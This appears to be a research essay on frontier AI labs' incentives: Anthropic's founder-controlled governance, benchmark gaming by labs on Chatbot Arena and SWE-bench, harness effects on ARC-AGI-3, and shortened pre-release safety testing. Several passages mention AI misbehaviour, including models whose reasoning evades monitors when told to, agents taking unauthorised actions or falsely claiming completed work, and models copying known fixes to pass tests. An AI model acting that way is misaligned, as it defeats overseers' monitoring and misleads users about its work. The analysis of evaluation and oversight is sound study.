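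Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its managers some protection from shareholders. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) describes this status as requiring the company to balance shareholders' interests against responsible AI development for humanity's long-term benefit. That duty doesn't set a minimum for safety spending, and directors could argue that staying at the frontier serves the public too.

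Voting control is a stronger protection. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and four of them can decide an ordinary question. Each keeps a say even after selling or giving away up to 98% of the stock they held at the listing, so a founder can help run the company with little personal stake in its share price. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, can appoint a majority of the board, although thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Anthropic warns that its founders may make decisions that reduce the value of investors' shares.

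Outside shareholders can't vote to make Anthropic hurry. They can sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones, which matters to a company that may need much more capital. Suppliers have more leverage, because Google can claim its minimum payments no matter who controls the board. Lenders also expect repayment, and thezvi reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated just below investment grade.

Founder control also protects founders who want to go faster. In September, Amodei called for labs to slow down, and ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The company said he meant future models that could fully automate AI research. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic won't slow down alone, except by admitting outside evaluators, and it considers self-improving AI central to its business. The corporate structure makes a costly delay possible, but whether one happens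 depends on what a small group of people believe about the race.

### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the delay. Many AI-related shares rose on the same day, so the gain is not strong evidence that investors reward caution. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026), the S&P 500 gained 0.65% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 1.45%, while the storage companies Seagate and Western Digital and the security company Palo Alto Networks each gained more than 10%.

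Anthropic's shares rose about 14 percentage points more than the Nasdaq, but only about five or six more than the storage companies' shares. It is hard to say which comparison is better, because analysts normally use months of trading to estimate how a share moves with the market, and Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks. Its price had already risen 24% from a low of $73.85 on 25 November to the close two days later, before Amodei's announcement. The whole market was also unusually unstable. AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 had briefly dropped more than 11% below its record earlier in the month.

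Other news about Anthropic could also have raised the price. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) points out that the index provider MSCI added the shares to a global index at that day's close, which obliges funds that track the index to buy them. There was also speculation about strong November sales and a coming announcement on encryption. Amodei's essay called for laws that would slow other labs as well, so some investors may have been buying in the hope of regulation that favoured Anthropic. The price slipped 2.6% the next day in trading before the American market opened.

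AI shares had fallen sharply after Amodei urged labs to slow down in September and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. That fall isn't directly comparable with the November rise, because an industry-wide slowdown threatens chip suppliers' sales in a way that a six-week delay at one lab does not. The rise is weak evidence that investors don't punish every delay, since any alarm about this one was too small to outweigh the day's good news. But it doesn't show that the delay caused the rise. That would take similar reactions to several delays at different labs, preferably on days with less other news.

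### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also has enormous plans for compute, but it has no public share price for investors to react to each day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called going public in 2026 "ill-advised". The company still has to persuade private investors to fund it, and in September it was seeking money at a valuation of more than $1.2 trillion. It shares the expected costs of its $500 billion Stargate data-centre plan with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX, so it would pay less than the headline figure.

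OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds even though it needed new capital. This is evidence that a lab that depends on investors does not always launch on time. However, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it already had a strong new product to sell.

Google can cover a slow year in AI with income from advertising and its other businesses, while Anthropic earns almost all its revenue from AI. Google also earns money when a rival succeeds, through its shares in Anthropic and at least $114.5 billion in computing fees. If dependence on AI revenue were the main reason labs put models first, Google should feel less pressure than Anthropic and be more willing to delay a model.

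There is little evidence that Google's other income shields it from investor pressure. It has been seeking fresh funding for its data centres, and its investors also pay attention to how its models compare with rivals'. Shares in its parent company, Alphabet, rose 7.35% on 30 November after the investment bank Jefferies placed Google's Gemini Neon among the best frontier models. That is a single price move on the same unusual day as Anthropic's, and it is hard to interpret for the same reasons. A better test would compare the compute and staff that Google DeepMind and Anthropic each assign to safeguards. Anthropic's estimate that 6% of its research compute went to safety is too broad for that, because it doesn't separate safeguards outside the model from research on the model itself.

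## What do benchmark rankings reward, and what do they leave out?

Few investors or customers can test a dozen frontier models themselves, so many rely on benchmark scores. These mostly measure how well a model completes set tasks. Some design work outside the model also raises scores, especially work on the parts of a harness that help an agent remember what it has done. Permissions, monitoring and incident response add almost nothing to a score.

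### How a score becomes an incentive

A lab usually announces a model with a launch table, which compares the model's benchmark scores with those of older and competing models. Other organisations run public leaderboards that rank models from many labs. A buyer choosing among twenty models can use either to pick three to try, and may never try the rest. High rankings can help AI companies win customers and sometimes hire engineers and researchers, according to Forlini's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026).

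Scores also affect decisions inside labs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that a lab often ends development with several candidate versions of a model, each better at different tasks, and that a clear lead on a leaderboard can decide which one it releases. Forlini reports that different research teams at OpenAI are responsible for different metrics and send their results to a central team. Each team therefore has a number to improve, though it is unclear whether anyone's pay or promotion depends on it. Improving the number is also technically convenient, because a benchmark task with an automatic grader has the same form as a reinforcement-learning task.

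### Forty rows in one launch table

OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The table in its announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, has 40 rows:

| What the row measures | Rows | Rows with a competitor's score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, such as coding, mathematics or computer use | 34 | 26 |
| Safety of the model's own behaviour | 5 | 1 |
| Safety with a deployment safeguard added | 1 | 0 |

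The last row comes from a test of computer tasks that OpenAI chose because they tend to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, failed 22.0% of the time alone and 4.3% with Auto-review, a second model that checks an agent's actions. Astra failed 2.4% of the time alone and 1.8% with Auto-review. Auto-review removed about four fifths of Sol's failures but only a quarter of Astra's, and Astra alone did better than Sol with Auto-review. This supports prioritising better models over added safeguards, at least on OpenAI's own test.

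Another row, on circumvention, probably counts how often a model tried to get round a refusal by Auto-review. That measures how the model behaves when a safeguard blocks it, not how many dangerous actions the safeguard misses. The table has no row for how quickly staff respond to an alert or how well permissions contain an agent.

Astra also did worse than Sol on a safety measure in the announcement. Its written reasoning was harder to monitor in tests where the models were explicitly told to evade monitoring. This matters for deployment because OpenAI's monitors check an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI reports the decline in the text but leaves it out of the table.

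Five of the capability rows concern cybersecurity, where a higher score also means a more dangerous model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran that test without production safeguards, so the score is for a system that ordinary customers could not use. The version it released refuses to write even a demonstration of such an attack.

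OpenAI did publish some unfavourable comparisons, such as Astra's 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, against 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It also had a good reason for some of the gaps in the table, having left the Fable models out of three science tests because they refused most of the questions. But a buyer can compare Astra with a competitor on three quarters of the capability rows and only one of the six safety rows.

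### Choosing the best of many variants

Singh and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which anyone can enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, a method of estimating strength from paired contests. On the usual scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

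where A and B are the two models' scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 25 points means winning about 54%.

Singh and colleagues combined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some labs tested many unnamed variants of a model and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants in March 2025, just before it launched Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March.

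Testing many variants raises the published score even if the variants are equally good. If their measured scores vary around the same average with a standard deviation of σ, the best of 10 will be about 1.5σ above that average, and the best of 50 about 2.2σ. The size of the gain therefore depends on σ, but the paper is inconsistent on this point, reporting a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

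The leaderboard's operator, then called LMArena and now Arena, replied that the researchers had chosen the variance in their simulation arbitrarily. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is roughly what luck alone would produce. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 identical models would gain about 14. A much larger gain would require variants that really differ in how much voters like them.

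Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena correctly pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise, but a lab that can publish the higher of two results still benefits from that noise. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first public reply also did not address labs picking their best result.

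The leaderboard also supplies labs with data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of it. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts graded by a language model, without human votes. The researchers had already argued that ArenaHard results correlate closely with the leaderboard's. Many of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena, and they began the study because they thought the site was showing one of those models too rarely.

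Meta went further than picking a variant and customized its Llama 4 entry. LMArena wrote that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, as Forlini recounts.

The operator has since changed some of its rules. Under a policy published that September (LMArena, 2025), the score of a model tested before release stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after release. The operator also lists every model it retires. The April 2026 policy (Arena, 2026) also requires a lab offering early public access to a model to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. But labs can still test several variants privately and withdraw them, although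 Singh and colleagues had asked the operator to publish every score and limit the number of variants. Votes cast after release remove the effect of luck, but they can't correct for a lab choosing a version because it suits Arena's voters.

Even a small advantage can change the order at the top. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that Anthropic led in March 2026 with 1,503 points, followed by xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481). By LMArena's own estimate, 50 private tests could temporarily have lifted xAI or Google into first place.

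### Broken coding tests

By 2025, the tables of results that labs published at model launches usually included SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. A model gets a description of a bug and the project's code, and passes if its fix satisfies tests it can't see. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

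OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82. In one case, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so correct fixes failed. This error rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately audited the hardest problems. If the rest were sound, about 16% of the full set would be faulty.

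If nobody could solve the faulty problems without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI also found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce parts of the original fixes, evidently because they had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had improved over the previous six months.

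OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and engineers found 249 (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable.

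By either of OpenAI's counts, fewer than 73% of the tasks were sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes. The research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A lab that focused on this ranking could therefore have moved up without making its model better at programming.

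### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games. A player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on the day Astra launched. Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

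The standard harness gives every lab's model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but it has to decide what to keep. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

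The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning from one action to the next. When the history gets too long, it condenses earlier material instead of deleting it. Both are ordinary features of OpenAI's interface for developers, and OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT and Codex. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, on games that it keeps out of public view:

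| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored far higher at the lowest effort with memory preserved than at maximum effort without preserved memory. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less ($18,817) than the run that scored 62.7% ($26,098).

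OpenAI's launch table lists Astra's score of 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in the standard harness. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it changed two settings for Astra, but doesn't mention that Sol was scored without those changes. Many news outlets repeated the comparison, including The Next Web, whose *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects its earlier coverage.

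In the standard harness, the score rose 55 points, from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. Changing Astra's harness added another 37. How much of the gain is credited to the model depends on which change is counted first. In July, OpenAI's two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. If Sol gained the same 25 points on the hidden games, the new model would account for about 67 of the 92 points. So the model probably accounts for between 60% and 73% of the improvement in OpenAI's table, and the harness for the rest.

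A harness can make an even bigger difference. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents claims that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it is consistent with OpenAI's finding in July that harness settings caused much of Sol's trouble with the games.

ARC Prize now reports both scores, which is useful because the standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter is closer to what customers use. OpenAI gained 37 points from software outside the model, which complicates the claim that benchmarks push labs to focus on the model. However, that software manages memory. A permission prompt or a monitor would not have raised the score, and might have lowered it by interrupting the agent.

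### Which safety scores do labs publish?

Stanford HAI's AI Index finds that almost all leading developers report capability benchmarks, but that their reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks, which cover safety, fairness and factual accuracy, "remains sparse". Most entries in the index's comparison table are empty, according to the trade publication AI News. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the benchmarks, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, which tests whether users can trick a model into helping with forbidden requests.

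The index tracks particular public benchmarks, but labs do much of their testing with private ones, so an empty entry doesn't mean that a lab skipped safety testing. Four of the six safety rows in Astra's launch table have "internal" in their names. A private test can be more relevant to a lab's products and is harder to train on by accident, but outsiders can't repeat it, and competitors have no shared score to beat. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that Astra's system card, the report on its tests and safeguards, doesn't give the number of items in OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark.

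The theory of measured and unmeasured tasks would predict this imbalance, but there could also be a simpler cause. A coding test can check whether a program works, while people disagree about what counts as a fair or harmful answer.

### Ranking what agents do

Public rankings of how agents behave in use are very new. In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, which ranks models by what happens in real sessions, such as how often users download the resulting files, object to the agent's actions or have to retry. On 8 October Arena added an Alignment Index, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The index covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion, which presumably includes claiming to have finished work that hasn't been done.

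Such behaviour is hard to score. Agent Arena's measure of steerability originally rewarded models for fixing a mistake after a user corrected them, so a model earned no credit if it got everything right and had more chances to earn credit if it made more mistakes. Arena changed the formula in September. Two weeks later it changed its measure of command-line errors, partly because the old rules had counted correct tests and empty searches as failures.

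These rankings still give little information about safeguards. An agent that attempts an unauthorised action loses points on the Alignment Index, even though a customer's permissions might have blocked it. Arena names the harness for a few entries on its coding leaderboard, such as GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness. A similar practice for safety could let buyers compare whole products, including their sandboxes and reviewers.

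Labs have begun to compete on agents' safety, though mostly with tests they chose themselves. OpenAI's launch table lists a failure rate on computer tasks of 2.4% for its own model, Astra, and 9.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI ran both in a generic harness without Auto-review or Codex's confirmation rules, and it warns that the companies' own safeguards still differ. Anthropic commissioned the prompt-injection tests in which its models did far better than OpenAI's. Labs show less sign of competing on Arena's behavioural rankings. Astra's launch table has no row from Agent Arena, but it has none from Arena's other leaderboards either, and the Alignment Index did not yet exist.

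### Marketing or research budgets?

Much of the work that goes into rankings takes few resources. Forlini compared archived copies of Astra's launch announcement and found that OpenAI had changed several scores within hours. The published hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2%, then returned to 4.2%, and the coding score rose from 57.7% to 57.9%. Some changes favoured Anthropic, and OpenAI said it was correcting the figures to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes like these are common.

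OpenAI's revision of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score looks like another case of choosing the best result. The draft it sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published score of 99.9% matches the result at high effort, and OpenAI states that its table uses the best score at any effort. A run costs less than $20,000, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on compute. Practices like these change how a lab presents its model without taking resources from safeguards.

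Some evidence suggests that rankings also affect research. Meta adapted a version of Llama 4 to people's preferences, which took engineering work as well as publicity. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI writes that flawed evaluations can distort "research priorities". OpenAI thus directly acknowledges that scores influence what its researchers work on, but it gives no example or amount of money.

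Coding shows why the effect is hard to measure. Labs have worked hard on coding, which features heavily in rankings but also brings in billions of dollars from customers. OpenAI's withdrawal from the two SWE-bench benchmarks offers a possible test. Its investment in coding should have fallen or moved towards whatever the newer benchmarks measure if rankings had been driving it, and changed little if customers had. Astra's launch table still has six rows on coding, all from other tests, but OpenAI does not publish what it spends on coding research.

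## What do launch races and press coverage do to testing before release?

In May 2024, OpenAI ran its tests for catastrophic risks on GPT-4o in a single week because its leaders had already set the launch date. A lab can end up rushing like this when a rival's launch leads it to bring its own date forward, or when publicity around the launch makes the date hard to postpone. It is much harder to show how much either pressure has reduced testing, and one important outside evaluator got more time with OpenAI's new models during 2025.

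### One week for GPT-4o

Three anonymous people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to speed through tests of GPT-4o to meet its May launch date, according to a July 2024 article reprinted in the Sun Journal. Before the tests began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party. The tests were the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for checking whether a model could help cause a catastrophe.

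A representative of the preparedness team, also anonymous, told the Post that one week was enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". He had agreed with company leaders in April that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff rehearsed the tests in advance and had human evaluators ready in several cities. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful, and said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

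The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favour because it let the company act on a bad result without missing its launch date. It was less useful for results that were hard to interpret. The preparedness team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which advises OpenAI's leaders on such results, that it would have little time to analyse them.

OpenAI also did other testing of GPT-4o over a longer period. It says more than 70 external experts helped assess the model's risks. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, infers from the system card that red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful behaviour, worked on versions of the model for about two and a half months before launch.

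GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a launch date reducing the time for safety tests, because someone who helped run the tests confirmed it. But the Washington Post didn't report why OpenAI's leaders chose that date. They may have been worried about a rival, wanted publicity, or had a product ready to sell.

### DeepSeek and the Financial Times report

A rival's release affected OpenAI's schedule in January 2025. After the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed impressively for its price, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it on X and wrote that "we will pull up some releases", The Hill reported. He didn't say that OpenAI would test those releases less, and a company can bring a launch forward without reducing testing if it finishes other work sooner or releases a model it had been holding for a later date.

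In April 2025, the Financial Times linked OpenAI's race with competitors to shorter safety testing. Semafor's 11 April summary of the report, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, says testers had only days to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the shorter periods "reckless". Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* cites a source who said some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

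The sources also criticised what OpenAI tested. The company had committed to testing for misuse with models fine-tuned on a dangerous subject. This extra training can reveal abilities that ordinary prompts miss, but OpenAI had reportedly done it only with older, less capable models. The company also tested checkpoints, which are versions saved during development, instead of the exact models it released. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

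OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework.

METR's experience doesn't fit the Financial Times report well. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, before R1 came out, and seven days with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, just after it. It had two to three weeks with o3 and o4-mini that April. Other testers, including OpenAI's own staff, may well have had much less time than METR.

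GPT-4 is also an unusual starting point. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* notes that METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in early 2023 but afterwards seemed to have no special access to new models for some time. So METR's access, at least, did not decline steadily from months to days.

No single case shows a rival causing a lab to test less. GPT-4o had a fixed launch date and compressed testing, but OpenAI is not known to have been responding to a rival. Altman's post shows that a rival affected OpenAI's schedule, but it doesn't mention testing. Only the anonymous sources in the Financial Times connect competition to reduced testing. They may be right, since people inside a company often know why it is hurrying, but they might not know about every test that other teams ran.

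### Can automation replace time?

OpenAI's defence is strongest for tests that repeat the same task many times. Suppose a model tries to delete other people's files in one of every 10,000 sessions. The probability that an evaluator sees this at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance in each session and n is the number of independent sessions. An evaluator who can run 1,000 sessions a day has a 26% chance of seeing the behaviour in three days and an 86% chance in twenty. If automation allowed ten times as many sessions a day, three days would give a 95% chance.

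Automation helps less when the evaluator doesn't yet have the right test. If none of the scenarios could lead the model to delete files, running them a million times won't reveal that problem. In early 2026, the evaluation company Apollo Research expected to need significant time to develop experiments for Claude Opus 4.6, so it gave no formal assessment before Anthropic released the model.

Some evaluators also lack the access they need for large automated tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some had only days to test a model, down from weeks. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. Automation can't explain the shorter window for evaluators who run out of permitted queries before they finish. Competition is one possible cause, and another is the rising cost of larger tests,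 which use more computing power.

Short testing windows probably harm deployment-level tests most. A lab can give a model a set of biology questions overnight, but testing an agent with its tools, permissions and monitors takes much more preparation, so a lab in a hurry has a practical reason to test the model more thoroughly than the system around it. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary more as tests expand from a model to a system and then to several agents. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also reports a warning from Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research that results may reveal little about behaviour outside the test setting.

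### How long evaluators get

Miclchen used an AI model to help collect public statements about evaluators' access and checked some of them by hand. The figures cover only tests whose length was disclosed, so they may not be typical. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, and SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

| Model and release date | Outside evaluator | Time for testing |
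|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
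| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These testing windows don't form a clear trend, because the evaluators were testing for different dangers, but they do show that Anthropic, despite its reputation for caution, has often given outsiders less time than OpenAI has. Anthropic described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

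Almost all the testing windows are shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends as a minimum for most serious risks and test methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, says that substantially new systems often need that long. GPT-5 came closest, with METR receiving a first version of the model four weeks before launch, though it is unclear whether METR kept access for the whole period.

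Four weeks is a long time to spend testing a model at the labs' current pace. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, so testing the finished model for four weeks would have taken up almost 40% of the gap. Testing earlier checkpoints would avoid much of that delay, but the results might not apply to the released version.

### What evaluators can see

An extra week of testing helps evaluators more when they can examine the model closely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, evaluators can only send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access is complete, including the ability to fine-tune the model.

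Black-box access through a product's normal filters can mislead evaluators, because they can't tell whether the model could have given an answer that a filter blocked. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that OpenAI let at least some outside evaluators of GPT-5 use versions without safety filters or without training to refuse harmful requests. These versions show more clearly what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards.

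Charnock and colleagues think black-box access may be enough for a minor update. They recommend grey-box access for large jumps in capability, and white-box access when a release decision depends on the result. Deeper access and more time reduce false alarms. They also reduce the risk of missing a dangerous ability, partly because evaluators can design new tests and fix faulty ones. But a lab has to assign staff to supervise the work, the evaluators might leak secrets, and long tests can interfere with release schedules.

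Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that companies give evaluators access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. He thinks this is why testing windows are short and access is limited. A lab can therefore usually shorten testing to save time without breaking any rule, and an evaluator who complains risks getting even less access next time.

### Late and missing system cards

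Several labs released models in 2025 without the usual report on their tests and safeguards. In some cases the lab had tested the model but not published the results, which is less serious than not testing it, but outsiders often couldn't tell which had happened.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview in March 2025. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the lack of a report appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. A week later, Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which said that a detailed technical report would come only after the 2.5 series became generally available. Google appears to have published a longer report in late June.

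In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them and that the UK AISI and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The lawmakers wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. Otherwise, a lab can call a launch a preview and delay its safety report while people are already using the model.

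OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. TechCrunch quoted a spokesperson as saying that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" (excerpt on AllSides, 2025). OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks, so the extra danger from GPT-4.1 was probably smaller. However, OpenAI decides for itself which of its models are at the frontier, and it had promoted GPT-4.1 by citing the model's results on programming benchmarks.

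xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. The company did publish xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) the following April, with tests for malicious use and loss of control. Grok 4.5 then launched without a card on 9 July 2026, the day OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available, according to Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. That article comes from a site that appears to use AI reporters, so it is weak evidence. Even if it is right, two launches on the same day don't show that one caused the other to hurry.

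A launch race could explain why a model card arrives a few weeks late. It is a poorer explanation for a card that never appears, because the lab could have finished it after the launch. In those cases, the lab may have seen little benefit in publishing the card, or may not have wanted to give critics more material.

### When Anthropic waited

Anthropic delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 for safety tests while under pressure from rivals and investors, according to Infobae's account of a Bloomberg article. The model was almost ready when members of the safety team warned Dario Amodei that it might help someone make biological weapons. Competitors were hurrying to present their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that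 the model was less dangerous than feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also covered this situation. It required stronger safeguards for a model that could substantially help people with basic technical knowledge make such weapons. If Anthropic couldn't provide those safeguards immediately, it had to weaken the model or delay the release. A rule like this makes waiting easier, because the company commits to it before knowing how much it would lose by delaying.

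The case shows that a lab can delay a launch despite pressure to release, but the delay was short and the results were reassuring, so Anthropic never had to decide whether to give up the launch. Amodei still called the decision painful, which suggests that even a few days' delay was hard to accept. Labs held back releases for longer in late 2026, but only after their agents had caused serious incidents.

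### What gets press coverage?

Google's launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro is an example of labs competing for attention. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* describes how a new image feature in ChatGPT overshadowed the model, even though Gemini ranked first on many benchmarks. Google's announcement discussed the model's capabilities at length but never used the word "safety", which suggests that Google expected people to care more about capabilities than safety. It doesn't show that Google tested the model less to get more coverage.

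Press coverage can also make labs more careful. Google published its Gemini card a week after Fortune reported that it was missing. After GPT-4o's release, while the Post was asking about its tests, OpenAI promised to allow more time for testing. Google may have planned to publish then anyway, and OpenAI's promise doesn't show that it tested for longer. But both companies had to answer questions they might otherwise have ignored.

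After the agent incidents of July to September 2026, news outlets covered even the terms of evaluators' access. NPR reported on evaluators' conflicts of interest and their weak position in dealing with labs. In October, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explained to ordinary technology users that labs still control much of what evaluators can see and publish. These articles are too few to show whether safeguards now take up a larger share of AI news.

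A content analysis could measure that share. Researchers would draw random samples of AI articles from before July and after September, then record whether each article discussed safeguards and whether a company announcement had prompted it. They would need roughly 700 articles from each period to reliably detect a rise from 10% to 15% in the share that discussed safeguards. They would also have to count reports of the incidents separately, because those reports would raise the share even if coverage of launches hadn't changed.

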